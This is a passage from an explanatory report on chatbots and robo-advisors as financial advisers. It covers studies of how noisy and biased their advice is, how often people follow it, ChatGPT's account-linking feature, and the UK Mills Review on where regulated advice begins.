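Human advisers are also inconsistent with each other. In a study summarized by the University of Zurich (2025), bankers at one Swiss bank and two early chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, scored the risk profiles of the same ten clients. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots' did. Different bankers at that bank might therefore give the same client different advice. A chatbot's advice might also change if the client answers a question differently on another day.

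### Three ways to steady the advice

Clients are unlikely to notice the problem because they never see the advice they would have gotten with a different answer. They may also misjudge the advice they do see. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a user study by Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues, found that people seemed insensitive to the quality of a chatbot's advice. They were more satisfied with an extroverted version of the chatbot, and trusted it more, even though it gave worse advice. So whoever runs the adviser has to fix the problem, and Bakshi and colleagues tested three ways to do that.

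The simplest remedy was a line in the prompt warning that the answer was not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different one a couple of years later. For six of the seven models, the average movement in advice was 11 to 18 points without the warning and 4 to 9 points lower with it. That average includes households that gave the same answer twice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came close to the movement that the correction would allow.

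But the models did not apply the correction. The formula moves a client toward the typical answer of people with her age, income and savings, while the models moved everyone toward a moderate portfolio and gave more weight to age. They raised the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, and lowered it by 6 to 8 points for clients at the two highest levels of risk tolerance.

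The second remedy was to ask more questions. The models were also given each person's answers from the Basel and Berlin study about how likely they were to put part of their income into a growth fund, a conservative stock or government bonds. With these answers, the advice changed less when the risk rating changed, but it also differed less between people. Relative to those differences, the advice from six of the seven models was no steadier. The advice also became more cautious, by 6 to 12 points.

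Those questions were about particular products, so they measured something a little different from general willingness to take risk. Three equally good questions about the same attitude ought to help, because much of the noise would cancel out. A standard formula gives the reliability of their average:

3 × 0.47 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 0.73

Averaging the answers to three such questions cuts the noise to a third without changing the real part. The weight on the answers would rise from 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.53) = 0.33 to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.53 ÷ 3) = 0.60, so an adviser could justifiably follow the client nearly twice as closely. Nobody has yet tested this on the models. A robo-advisor can easily ask all three questions, and a chatbot can too, but only if its operator makes sure that it does.

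The third remedy was to ask the client what she meant. For 200 of the survey households, Bakshi and colleagues told the models that the client's 2007 answer was her previous one. They then changed her current answer by one level, toward more risk for half the clients and less for the other half. Before giving advice, the adviser asked which statement described the client now. If her answer differed from the previous one, the adviser asked whether she had changed her mind, misunderstood the question or was unsure.

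The client's reply followed a script. In one version she explained that she had misread the statements and that her old answer still held. In the other she confirmed that she had changed her mind. A good adviser should ignore the new answer in the first case and act on it in the second. The models' average change in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points, was:

| | Client had made a mistake | Client had changed her mind |
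|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| With the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After the clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Without the question, the model can't distinguish the two clients, so the warning can only weaken its response to both. With the question, the unwanted change nearly disappeared and the models followed the genuine change in full. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the back-and-forth.

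This is a best case. Real clients give vaguer replies, and someone whose mood has shifted may sincerely believe that she has changed her mind for good. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether a chatbot would ask it unprompted. Asking it also requires the client's previous answer, which Wealthfront has on file for Ruth but a conversational assistant has only if it remembers an earlier conversation. Without that answer, an assistant could still ask when the client's stated attitude clashes with her circumstances, which is roughly what ESMA expects of firms.

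### Correcting a client and overriding her

If a client says she will accept no risk, the warning can raise her recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22%. If she picked that answer in a bad week, 22% may be closer to what she wants. If she meant it, the adviser has told her to put more than a fifth of her savings in stocks after she asked for no risk. Bakshi and colleagues point out that one answer isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

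There is a reasonable argument for correcting her anyway. If Ruth holds no stocks between 41 and retirement, she may well run short of money. The correction also lowers the risk taken by people who sound bolder than they usually are. Over thousands of clients, an adviser who used it properly would misjudge people's attitudes by less, on average, than one who took every answer literally.

The correction replaces part of Ruth's answer with what similar people tend to say. That is reasonable for her capacity for loss, which depends on facts such as her income, debts and retirement date, because an adviser may understand the implications of those facts better than she does. But her willingness to take risk is hers to state. An adviser may see her answer as a poor measurement that needs correcting, but if it is an instruction, correcting it means disobeying her.

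Suitability law's treatment of caution fits the second view better. FINRA's requirement that customers can afford a commitment gives a broker grounds to recommend less risk than a customer wants. No comparable rule lets a broker recommend more risk than a customer says she will accept because people her age usually accept more. Wealthfront applies the same asymmetry by giving more weight to the more cautious of Ruth's two scores.

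Models' guesses about an investor's willingness to take risk may also be crude. Cho and colleagues had three older models answer Schwab's questionnaire as investors with different levels of wealth. GPT-4o's average risk score was 13 when it played someone with below-average wealth and 30 for someone with above-average wealth. An assistant that guessed Ruth's attitude this way would treat having less money as evidence of unwillingness to take risk.

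An adviser who thinks Ruth is too cautious can tell her so, show her what a portfolio without stocks would probably mean for her retirement, ask whether she still wants it, and accept her answer. This openness matters most when Ruth has fully delegated her investing. If a conversational assistant suggests 22% in stocks, she can refuse, but a robo-advisor that quietly adjusted her risk score would buy the stocks for her.

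A firm could also abuse the clarifying question. ESMA warns firms against prompting a client to update her profile so that an unsuitable product appears to suit her, and suggests looking for profiles that change too often or just before a purchase. A firm that earned more from stock funds could query only cautious answers, while Schwab, which earned more from cash, would have had a reason to query only bold ones. Either could claim that it was just checking. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this bias by putting the same question to every client, whichever way her answer had moved. A regulator could look for the bias in a firm's records by comparing how often the firm queries cautious and bold answers, and which way clients then change them.

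Bakshi and colleagues also suggest that a suitability assessment should report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again. For a robo-advisor like Wealthfront, an examiner could calculate this from the scoring rule. For a chatbot, someone has to resubmit the same client's details many times with a different answer. The main audit and its checks took about 47,000 requests to the seven models and cost about $98.

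## ChatGPT and other general chatbots as financial advisers

Bakshi and colleagues gave each model an organized summary of the client, but people who ask a chatbot about money write their own questions, often in two or three sentences, and leave out details they don't think to mention. Researchers have surveyed these people, simulated the effects of following the chatbots' advice, and checked the replies for factual errors, but they have barely begun to track what happens to users' actual money.

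### How many people ask

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary widely. In an early survey by FINRA's Investor Education Foundation, only 5% of respondents did, as InvestmentNews reported. *AI Financial Advice*, a study by Choukhmane and colleagues, cites 2025 surveys by the market research company J.D. Power and by Lloyds Banking Group that each put the share at around half of adults, in the US and Britain respectively. In the study's own US survey, 48% of respondents had asked an AI tool about money in the past three months, most often about saving or investing.

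Gallup found far fewer in a survey it ran with Edward Jones, the brokerage with the new hybrid robo-advisor. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports the results. The sample was 5,075 US adults in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record's *Adults Using AI for Financial Help But Few Trust It* (2026). Three-quarters had looked for financial guidance in the past year. Of those, 18% had used AI tools and 32% a professional adviser, so about one adult in seven had asked an AI.

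Part of the gap comes from who was surveyed. Gallup uses a panel built to represent the whole population, while Choukhmane and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. Its members probably use AI more than most people. Gallup's figure is the more reliable one for the US, although Edward Jones earns its revenue from human advisers. In Britain, 17% of 4,189 adults surveyed for the consumer organization Which? in September 2025 said they relied on AI for financial advice.

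No more than three in ten Gallup respondents had even some confidence in AI's financial expertise, compared with 79% for financial advisers. But chatbots are reaching people whom human advisers mostly don't serve. Among the people Gallup classed as financially stressed, 21% of those who looked for guidance had used AI and only 14% a professional adviser. Among the "financially fulfilled", 15% had used AI and 60% an adviser.

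### What ChatGPT can see and do

On May 15, 2026, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT. The feature started on the Pro plan and reached the cheaper Plus plan on June 25, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The company says more than 200 million people a month already ask ChatGPT questions about money.

Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts at more than 12,000 institutions. It can't see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. Users can also mention things their accounts don't show, such as a loan from their parents, and ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" for later conversations. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30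 days, but details from past conversations stay until the user deletes them.

OpenAI uses a request for help saving a little more to show how linked accounts change ChatGPT's answers. Without them, ChatGPT gives general tips, such as canceling subscriptions and moving money to savings on payday. With them, it adds up several months of spending by a user who earns $110,000 a year, proposes caps of $450 a month on dining and $300 on shopping, and estimates that the full plan could free up about $705 a month. OpenAI says the service is "not a replacement for professional financial advice", but that disclaimer doesn't determine whether a regulator would treat such a reply as regulated advice.

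ChatGPT would now have access to Ruth's $6,000 of credit-card debt even if she didn't mention it. It could also remember her last answer about risk, which would let it ask why a new one differed. But it might not use this information. In the 21-country test, leading models ignored households' balance sheets even when the prompt included them.

The finance feature only gives advice, but OpenAI plans to let users act on that advice inside ChatGPT. Its announcement describes a user who gets a credit-card recommendation, checks her odds of approval and applies, with the software company Intuit doing part of the work. In November, OpenAI introduced a separate Wallet feature that lets its AI agents make purchases for the user (Bonk, 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*).

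If a card issuer paid OpenAI for each application, OpenAI would have the same kind of incentive Schwab had with its clients' cash. Advertising could create a similar incentive, and according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT can read your bank statements now*, OpenAI hasn't said whether linked accounts will influence the ads on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI launched account linking on a plan without ads but hopes to offer it to everyone.

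### Simulating a lifetime of advice

To find out what chatbots recommend to ordinary people, Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser. One described their finances, another asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the last asked how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept 952 people after removing those whose answers looked AI-written or too vague. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount. The requests averaged 27 words each.

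The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year, the simulation picks messages written by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment, and swaps in the simulated person's own numbers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, replies in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turns the reply into dollar amounts that satisfy

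spending + new savings = income after tax

The savings can go into bonds, a broad stock fund, individual stocks, or other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. The simulation then randomly draws pay changes, job losses and market returns, and the next year begins.

One simulated person is 26, takes home $62,223 and has $24,380 saved. The messages assigned to her came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more but found it hard to justify the spending. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investing of 15% to 25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for bonds and $12,445 for the stock fund.

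Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to what economists recommend. A third of them owned no stocks, and the average share in stocks was about 30%. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds. The average share in stocks was about 65%, and the share fell after age 45. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings, but almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Of GPT-5.2's replies, 84% mentioned ready savings such as an emergency fund, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned them.

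Most of this improvement depends on following the advice for years. Applying a single reply to each respondent's current finances raised the average share in stocks by only about 5 points. The share rose by as much as 40 points when simulated people followed the advice every year.

### Round numbers, job loss and retirement

GPT-5.2's advice relies on simple rules. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the saving amounts were multiples of $5,000. In retirement, more than 98% of the recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. The life-cycle model, which calculates the best plan for each person, almost always had retirees withdraw more, so people who followed the advice would have lived more frugally than they needed to.

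Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β. Someone with a β of 0.96 values spending next year at 96% of the same spending today. The β that best fits GPT-5.2's advice is 1.034, which would mean valuing spending next year more than the same spending today. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high savings target might make sense if people usually save less than advised, but the target is too high for anyone who follows the advice exactly.

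The advice was worse for simulated workers who lost their jobs. Their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice had them cut their spending by a similar percentage, even though many had plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely falls because people draw on their savings. The workers had built emergency funds on GPT-5.2's advice, but it didn't tell them to use the money when they lost their jobs.

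GPT-5.2 also did little to correct portfolio drift. When rising stock prices take Ruth's portfolio from 60% stocks to 64%, Wealthfront brings it back to 60%. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and gave little advice about what they already held. Earlier research found that real households undo about half of such drift, but the simulated people undid almost none.

The researchers reduced some of these problems with a structured prompt that gave every relevant fact about the person, stated assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. The estimated β fell to 0.99, round numbers became less common, and spending dropped less after a job loss, but the portfolios still drifted.

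The same message can also produce noticeably different advice. When the researchers sent each respondent's messages to GPT-5.2 five times, the median standard deviation of the recommended share in stocks was 6.5 percentage points. Advice varied much less when prompts were repeated in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues, but those prompts asked directly for a percentage. Here GPT-5.2 wrote its advice in prose, and another model converted it into a percentage. The conversion accounted for little of the variation, so most of it came from differences in what GPT-5.2 wrote.

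Results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, so a newer version did not remove the weaknesses. The study has a large gap, though, because its simulated people can't borrow and it leaves out housing and insurance. "Debt" was among the most prominent words in the respondents' messages, yet the results don't show whether GPT-5.2 would have helped Ruth with her credit card.

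### Different people, different advice

To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation using messages from one group at a time. The simulated people faced the same job losses and market returns in every run, so any difference between groups came from the messages and the replies to them.

| Messages written by | Wealth at 60, relative to the other group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
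| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | 4.1% lower | 1.6 points less in stocks |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice | 5.7% lower | 4.3% less saved |
| Women | 4.1% lower | 2.9 points less in stocks |

A gap between men and women could arise because they ask for different things or because the model treats them differently. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

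change in stock share = D × (a woman wrote the message) + S × (the label is "I am a woman") + average for similar people

D measures demand, the effect of what women write, and S measures supply, the effect of the label on the model's reply. The estimates were −0.96 points for D and −0.54 for S. Relative to a man's message with a man's label, the recommended share in diversified stock funds changed as follows:

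| | Label "I am a man" | Label "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Message written by a man | 0 | −0.54 |
| Message written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point gap therefore came from what people asked and one-third from the model. Women wrote more about debt and safe products such as certificates of deposit, and men wrote more about stocks. If those messages reflect what people want, the model was right to respond to them. The remaining third is harder to defend because only the gender label changed. GPT-5.2 may have used gender to infer a person's attitude to risk or reproduced a stereotype from its training data.

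The gender label would move about $54 of Ruth's $10,000 out of stocks in a given year. This effect is small, but it can add up if people follow the advice every year. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes to the 4.1% wealth gap, because it measures one year at a time and uses blunter labels than most people would write. A chatbot that remembers past conversations might infer Ruth's gender without being told. Labels for race made no detectable difference to the advice.

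The French robo-advisor also recommended fewer stocks to women, but an examiner could confirm from its scoring rule that gender itself played no part. With a chatbot, it took a randomized experiment to find that one-third of the gender gap came from the model.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

Sensible general advice can still cost someone money if it includes a mistake about tax rules. In September 2025, Which? put 40 consumer questions, some of them about money, to six AI tools. One was "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account that shelters savings and investments from tax, and the annual limit on new deposits was £20,000. ChatGPT, whose default model at the time was GPT-5, and Microsoft's Copilot accepted the wrong figure and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, according to Laughlin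 in *Can you trust AI?*.

Which? later tested the free versions of five tools on 15 questions about personal finance. Gemini scored highest overall, at 68%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 60%. The scores are averages of experts' marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, so 60% doesn't mean that 40% of answers were wrong. But some mistakes were basic. ChatGPT invented a savings product and sent people to a pensions service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had expired in October 2024.

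Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that its own tests with web search turned on gave different results. Both points are reasonable, but a better average across many questions doesn't help someone who follows one wrong answer. In another check, Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT correctly suggested putting £20,000 of a £25,000 lump sum into an ISA. That question contained no false limit, so the answer doesn't show whether ChatGPT would now catch the original error.

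The strongest models have become much better at textbook questions. In March 2025, the best of four chatbots tested by Mind Matters (2025) scored 5 out of 12 on straightforward financial questions. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 often scored close to perfect on core topics such as diversification and retirement planning. Other models were less reliable. Scores among the six proprietary models ranged from 37% to 84% on debt and mortgages and from 40% to 100% on income tax. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Thinking, the finance feature's original default model, 79 out of 100 on its own benchmark.

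These tests mostly give the model the information it needs to answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (October 2026) examined what happens when some of it is missing. Three models answered 14 money questions in three wordings each, for 126 answers. With clearly labeled data, they got 7 wrong. When a lookup tool returned a sparse record whose figure measured something other than what the question asked about, they got 96 wrong. Four of five further models got between 99 and 113 wrong.

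In one case the models had to judge whether funds that hold large Indian companies had beaten the Nifty 50 stock index. All nine answers compared the funds with a figure of 7.6% and concluded that they had. Three answers said the 7.6% was for the version of the index that includes dividends, which is the benchmark Indian regulators require. The sparse record did not support that comparison.

Only one of the 162 answers that relied on sparse data included a question for the user. Chatbots do sometimes ask for missing information. When Which? asked five tools how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all five asked for the salary and three also asked about the deposit. A mortgage question is obviously incomplete without a salary, but a plausible number on the screen can make a question look complete. A chatbot may therefore need prompting to ask the clarifying question that worked so well for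 Bakshi and colleagues.

Linking a user's accounts to ChatGPT could make its financial advice worse as well as better. If Ruth has $10,000 in savings, ChatGPT would have her exact balance, but the balance wouldn't show that she has promised $4,000 of it to a roofer. ChatGPT would need her to confirm whether the money is free to invest.

### Chatbots compared with professionals

Chatbots can look too cautious compared with human advisers. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked 190 private bankers in Western Europe to choose one of seven portfolios, ranked from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest), for each of ten fictional clients. The bankers' average choice was 3.68. When GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 Flash-Lite did the same task with only the client's details in the prompt, GPT-4o's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

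Moving one step toward safety lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year. Baeckström and Matkovskyy calculate that, for every $100,000 invested, Gemini's clients would end up about $49,000 worse off after 20 years and GPT-4o's about $7,900 worse off. Their abstract gives the loss as only 1% to 7% of final wealth, which is hard to reconcile with the larger figure because $100,000 would have to grow to $700,000 for $49,000 to be 7% of it.

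Choukhmane and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since GPT-5.2 would move people into stocks. But they compared its advice with what ordinary Americans do, and a third of those people owned no stocks. Baeckström and Matkovskyy compared older models with bankers who advise the very rich. Both findings can be right, because an adviser can easily recommend more risk than the average household takes and less than a private banker would recommend.

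The bankers aren't an ideal standard either. Those who held more stocks themselves also reported more stocks in their real clients' portfolios. They took part in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models did, and the clients in the study were imaginary. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* reports that the researchers favor letting an AI draft the advice and a professional challenge or override it. The experiment at the German savings bank gives some reason to doubt this approach, because bankers' changes to the AI's recommendations there had no detectable effect on accuracy.

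The magazine Kiplinger ran a smaller comparison of chatbots and certified financial planners on five financial problems, *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* (Taylor, 2026). According to the CFP Board, which certifies the planners, the chatbots' answers were often sound but weak on personal circumstances and emotions. The board has an interest in that conclusion, but the accuracy tests also found that chatbots tend to go wrong when they know too little about the person.

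### Whether people act on the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues note that they measured the effect of following the advice, which is different from the effect of receiving it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested the difference in an experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each person divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise the choice. A performance-based bonus gave them a reason to take the task seriously.

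Half of them, chosen at random, saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o. The models had received the same information about the products, so the choice of model alone determined which advice people got. To measure its influence, Choi and colleagues placed every final portfolio on a line from 0, the conservative recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one, and calculated

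pass-through = average position of the aggressive group − average position of the conservative group

The result was about 0.37, on a scale where 0 means everyone ignored the advice and 1 means everyone copied it. About 81% of people changed their portfolios, and those who did generally moved about halfway toward the recommendation. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on the Sharpe ratio, so there is no evidence that it helped them invest more efficiently. This suggests that people adopt much of what a chatbot recommends, including its mistakes. The models date from 2024. The savers saw a single recommendation and couldn't ask questions about it, so a real conversation might be more or less persuasive.

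If followed in full, one reply from GPT-5.2 would raise the average respondent's share in stocks by about 5 percentage points. If people made about 40% of the recommended change (81% × one half), the increase would be roughly 2 points. Bianchi and Brière observed a 3-point increase in the stock share of French savers' accounts after they subscribed to a robo-advisor.

Choukhmane and colleagues cite some early evidence from real investors, a 2026 study of an AI-powered investment adviser by Moss, Wegner and Zechman. Investors acted on the adviser's recommendations, but those who intervened more tended to get worse returns for the risk they took. The adviser is a specialized investment service rather than a general chatbot, and people who intervene a lot may differ from the rest in other ways.

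Other figures are self-reported. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a company that sells access to professionals, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). The Daily Upside's *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients' Bank Accounts* mentions another survey in which 90% of Gen Z users found AI financial advice worthwhile or profitable. Neither figure measures how people would have done without the chatbot. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice to buy an index fund just before the market fell could have lost more than $100 even if the advice was good.

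Robo-advisors have produced much better evidence than chatbots because the firm that gives the advice usually also holds the account. Researchers could see which French savers rebalanced after an alert, what Vanguard's clients owned before and after they joined, and how many left after a loss. Those studies have self-selection problems, and their estimates of the benefits varied, but they measured what people did with real money. People who take ChatGPT's advice usually trade somewhere else, so no one has a record of both the advice and the trades.

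OpenAI's finance feature could change that, since ChatGPT can now see a user's balances and transactions after advising her. The company could offer the feature to randomly chosen users first, then compare the two groups' savings, debts and portfolios a few years later. It would also need consent to keep tracking users who disconnect their accounts, because it otherwise deletes their synced data within 30 days and the results would cover only those who stayed.

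## The UK Mills Review: where guidance ends and regulated advice begins

OpenAI has no duty to run that comparison or to show anyone the results. If a licensed adviser in Britain gave the same advice, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, could inspect the adviser's records, and an unhappy client could complain to an ombudsman. Someone who gets the advice from ChatGPT has neither protection, because the FCA regards general chatbots as outside its remit. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. His review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), came out in July, and its first recommendation is about this gap.

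### One pension question, four answers

Helen, a hypothetical 52-year-old in Leeds, has £60,000 in a personal pension on an investment platform. About 30% of it is in shares and the rest is in bonds and cash. She hopes to retire at 67 and asks, "Should I move my pension into shares?"

She could ask Pension Wise, a free government-backed service for people aged 50 and over. Its staff would explain that shares have usually grown faster than bonds over long periods but fallen further in bad years. They would help her find out what her pension holds but would not tell her what to do. This is guidance, which anyone can give without FCA authorization.

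Helen's pension platform could go further with targeted support, a regime that began on April 6, 2026. A firm with the right FCA permission defines groups of similar customers in advance and gives everyone in a group the same ready-made suggestion. The platform might define a group as customers in their early fifties who are more than ten years from retirement and have less than 40% in shares, and suggest a named fund with 60% in shares. The firm needs good reason to think the suggestion suits people in that group, and it has to tell Helen that this is not individual advice. Wealthfront similarly sorts clients into groups.

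An authorized adviser would ask about Helen's full circumstances. Suppose her husband has a secure pension that will cover their bills, so she could get through a bad decade in the markets. The adviser might tell her to move £18,000 from bonds into a particular global index fund, which would double her share in stocks to 60%. This is regulated advice, and the adviser must be able to show that it was suitable. Mills reports that only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated advice in a year.

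A chatbot could give her any of these answers. If she mentions her husband's pension, it may take that into account and name a fund.

| | Guidance | Targeted support | Regulated advice | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on | General facts | The customer's group | Her full circumstances | Whatever she tells it |
| Who may give it | Anyone | A firm with FCA permission | A firm with FCA permission | Any company, on the FCA's current view |
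| Ombudsman | Usually only if an authorized firm gave it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compensation if the firm fails | Generally no | Yes | Yes | No |

The Financial Ombudsman Service can order a firm to pay a customer more than £400,000. If an authorized firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. Neither compensates customers for an ordinary market fall if the advice was suitable. If Helen used a chatbot instead, she could try consumer law. Mills thinks this may help in some cases, but the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, found in 2025 that consumer law works better in some contexts than in others.

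### What makes an answer "advice" in the UK

In its guidance on the scope of its rules, the FCA generally treats advice on choosing between types of investment, such as shares or bonds, as generic advice that needs no license. Regulated advice has to be about a particular investment. So "put 70% in shares" is usually unregulated, but "put 70% in this fund" may be regulated.

This line doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. If shares beat Helen's other holdings by an average of 4 percentage points a year, going from 30% to 70% in shares would add 0.4 × £60,000 × 4% = £960 a year to her expected return, along with a good deal of risk. Choosing a global index fund that charges 0.1% over a similar one that charges 0.2% would save her 0.1% × £42,000 = £42 a year. The generic part of the answer therefore affects her expected return over twenty times as much as the part that names a fund.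 Naming the investment matters much more when it is a single company's shares or a fraud, and those cases justify the rule better.

A second feature of the law makes the FCA's position on chatbots harder to defend. Since 2018, a firm that already has FCA permission gives regulated advice only if it makes a personal recommendation, which is one it presents as suitable for the customer or bases on her circumstances. A company without permission needs authorization if it advises investors, by way of business, on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment, whether or not the advice is personal. Parliament meant to let firms with permission say more, but as a result the wording is stricter for a company like OpenAI than for Helen's pension platform.

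In an August trade press article, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett called for "serious scrutiny" of the FCA's view that users of general chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. The wording of the broader test supports him, but a company could argue that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of advising investors. It might also rely on an exclusion for periodicals and regularly updated news or information services whose main purpose is not investment advice. A general chatbot easily meets the purpose condition, but it is doubtful that a private reply to Helen belongs to a news or information service.

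### Mills's scale of autonomy

Mills took evidence from 140 written submissions, as well as panels and meetings in the UK and abroad. He describes AI by what is left for the human to do. The five roles come from a 2025 paper on AI agents:

| Human's role | What the AI does | Mills's example | Line between guidance and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request | Explains an account's features | Works well |
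| 2. Collaborator | Plans and acts with the person | Compares savings products with her input | Works well |
| 3. Consultant | Leads, and asks for her preferences | Builds a plan for switching products | Harder to apply |
| 4. Approver | Acts, but she signs off the key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval | Under pressure |
| 5. Observer | Acts within limits she has set | Carries out actions and logs them for review | May not match how people make decisions |

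ChatGPT's finance feature, which proposes spending plans, is already at about level 3. Mills expects the wider boundary of regulation, which he calls the perimeter, to come under strain even earlier, at level 2, where a chatbot can influence a choice through the products it compares and the order it lists them in.

Robo-advisors complicate Mills's account. The French service asks savers to approve its trades, which is level 4, and Wealthfront trades for Ruth within limits she agreed to, which is level 5. Regulators have supervised both kinds of service for years without needing a new boundary, because a firm behind each service accepted a license and answered for the results. So the strain Mills describes comes less from autonomy than from the absence of such a firm, and it would exist even if chatbots never made trades.

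### General-purpose assistants outside the rules

Mills calls what chatbots offer "advice-like support", meaning highly personalized support that would count as regulated advice if it fell within the FCA's scope. He worries that people may rely on it without realizing they have no protection. Regulated firms complained to him that companies outside the rules can offer more personal support than they can, because targeted support is tailored to groups. Mills also expects chatbot companies to add referral fees and paid placement, which could create a business much like financial advice before regulators react.

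Mills writes that he saw no technology firms trying to make financial services a core business. OpenAI doesn't sell pensions or loans, but before the review came out it announced the kind of commercial link he had in mind, a plan to take users from a credit-card recommendation to an application.

The evidence of harm is anecdotal. Debt advisers told Mills about people who had gotten wrong information from a chatbot before they came for help. The advisers then had to persuade them it was wrong, which can be hard because false information often keeps influencing people after it has been corrected.

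### What people think protects them

Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people online for the review between April 21 and 29, 2026. All of them had a bank account, as 98% of UK adults do, and Yonder set quotas for age, income-related traits such as housing, and internet skills. Of the 92% who had recently done a financial task such as budgeting or investing, 16% had used AI to help. That is about one in seven of all respondents, the same as Gallup's figure for the US.

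People used AI more for higher-stakes decisions. Among those who had looked for debt advice in the past year, 45% had used AI, compared with 29% for pensions and 8% for home insurance. But only 2% of the sample, about 100 people, had looked for debt advice, so the 45% represents about 45 people.

Yonder also described three future services. The share of people who would probably or definitely use each fell as the software did more:

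- 36% for AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations
- 30% for AI that also acts, but asks permission each time
- 20% for AI that acts by itself within preset goals

The FCA presented the last figure as equivalent to 11 million adults. Respondents were answering about hypothetical products, and people often overstate their interest in these. When the French employers' asset manager offered a real robo-advisor, 2.3% of employees subscribed.

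Yonder's findings on protection matter most for regulation. Only 40% of respondents knew that someone who took financial advice from a general AI tool would have no formal route to redress if something went wrong. The rest believed that some protection existed or didn't know. Yet 67% were worried about a lack of protection, and when Yonder asked what would make people more willing to use AI for their finances, the most common answer (32%) was clear protection if something went wrong.

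FCA researchers also held eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March, which helped them design the survey. Many participants assumed safeguards already existed. One asked, "Is there regulation or any back up? Or is it on you still?" Eight groups can't show how common this assumption is, but they help explain the survey result. People know the government regulates money, and they don't expect the rules to depend on which kind of company gave the answer.

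### The seven recommendations

Mills's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". He wants the FCA to review, within three to six months of his report, how people use general AI tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. Lawyers would work out how the line between guidance and advice applies to a conversation, and whether a general tool gives advice "by way of business". They would also consider when a chatbot is arranging a deal or advertising a financial product, since each has its own rules. The FCA would then rewrite its guidance, ask the government to change the law, or leave things as they are.

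In the meantime, Mills suggests that the FCA monitor how much people rely on chatbots and prepare tools for intervening. One is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a single activity under FCA rules without requiring the company to get full authorization. Such a rule could require chatbot companies to disclose paid placement in answers about money, for example, and regulate nothing else they do. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek more direct powers under this regime, under the rules for critical technology suppliers, and under the consumer and competition law that another regulator now enforces.

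The other six recommendations are to:

- strengthen coordination between regulators, in the UK and abroad
- monitor the move to autonomous systems and clarify how existing duties apply to them
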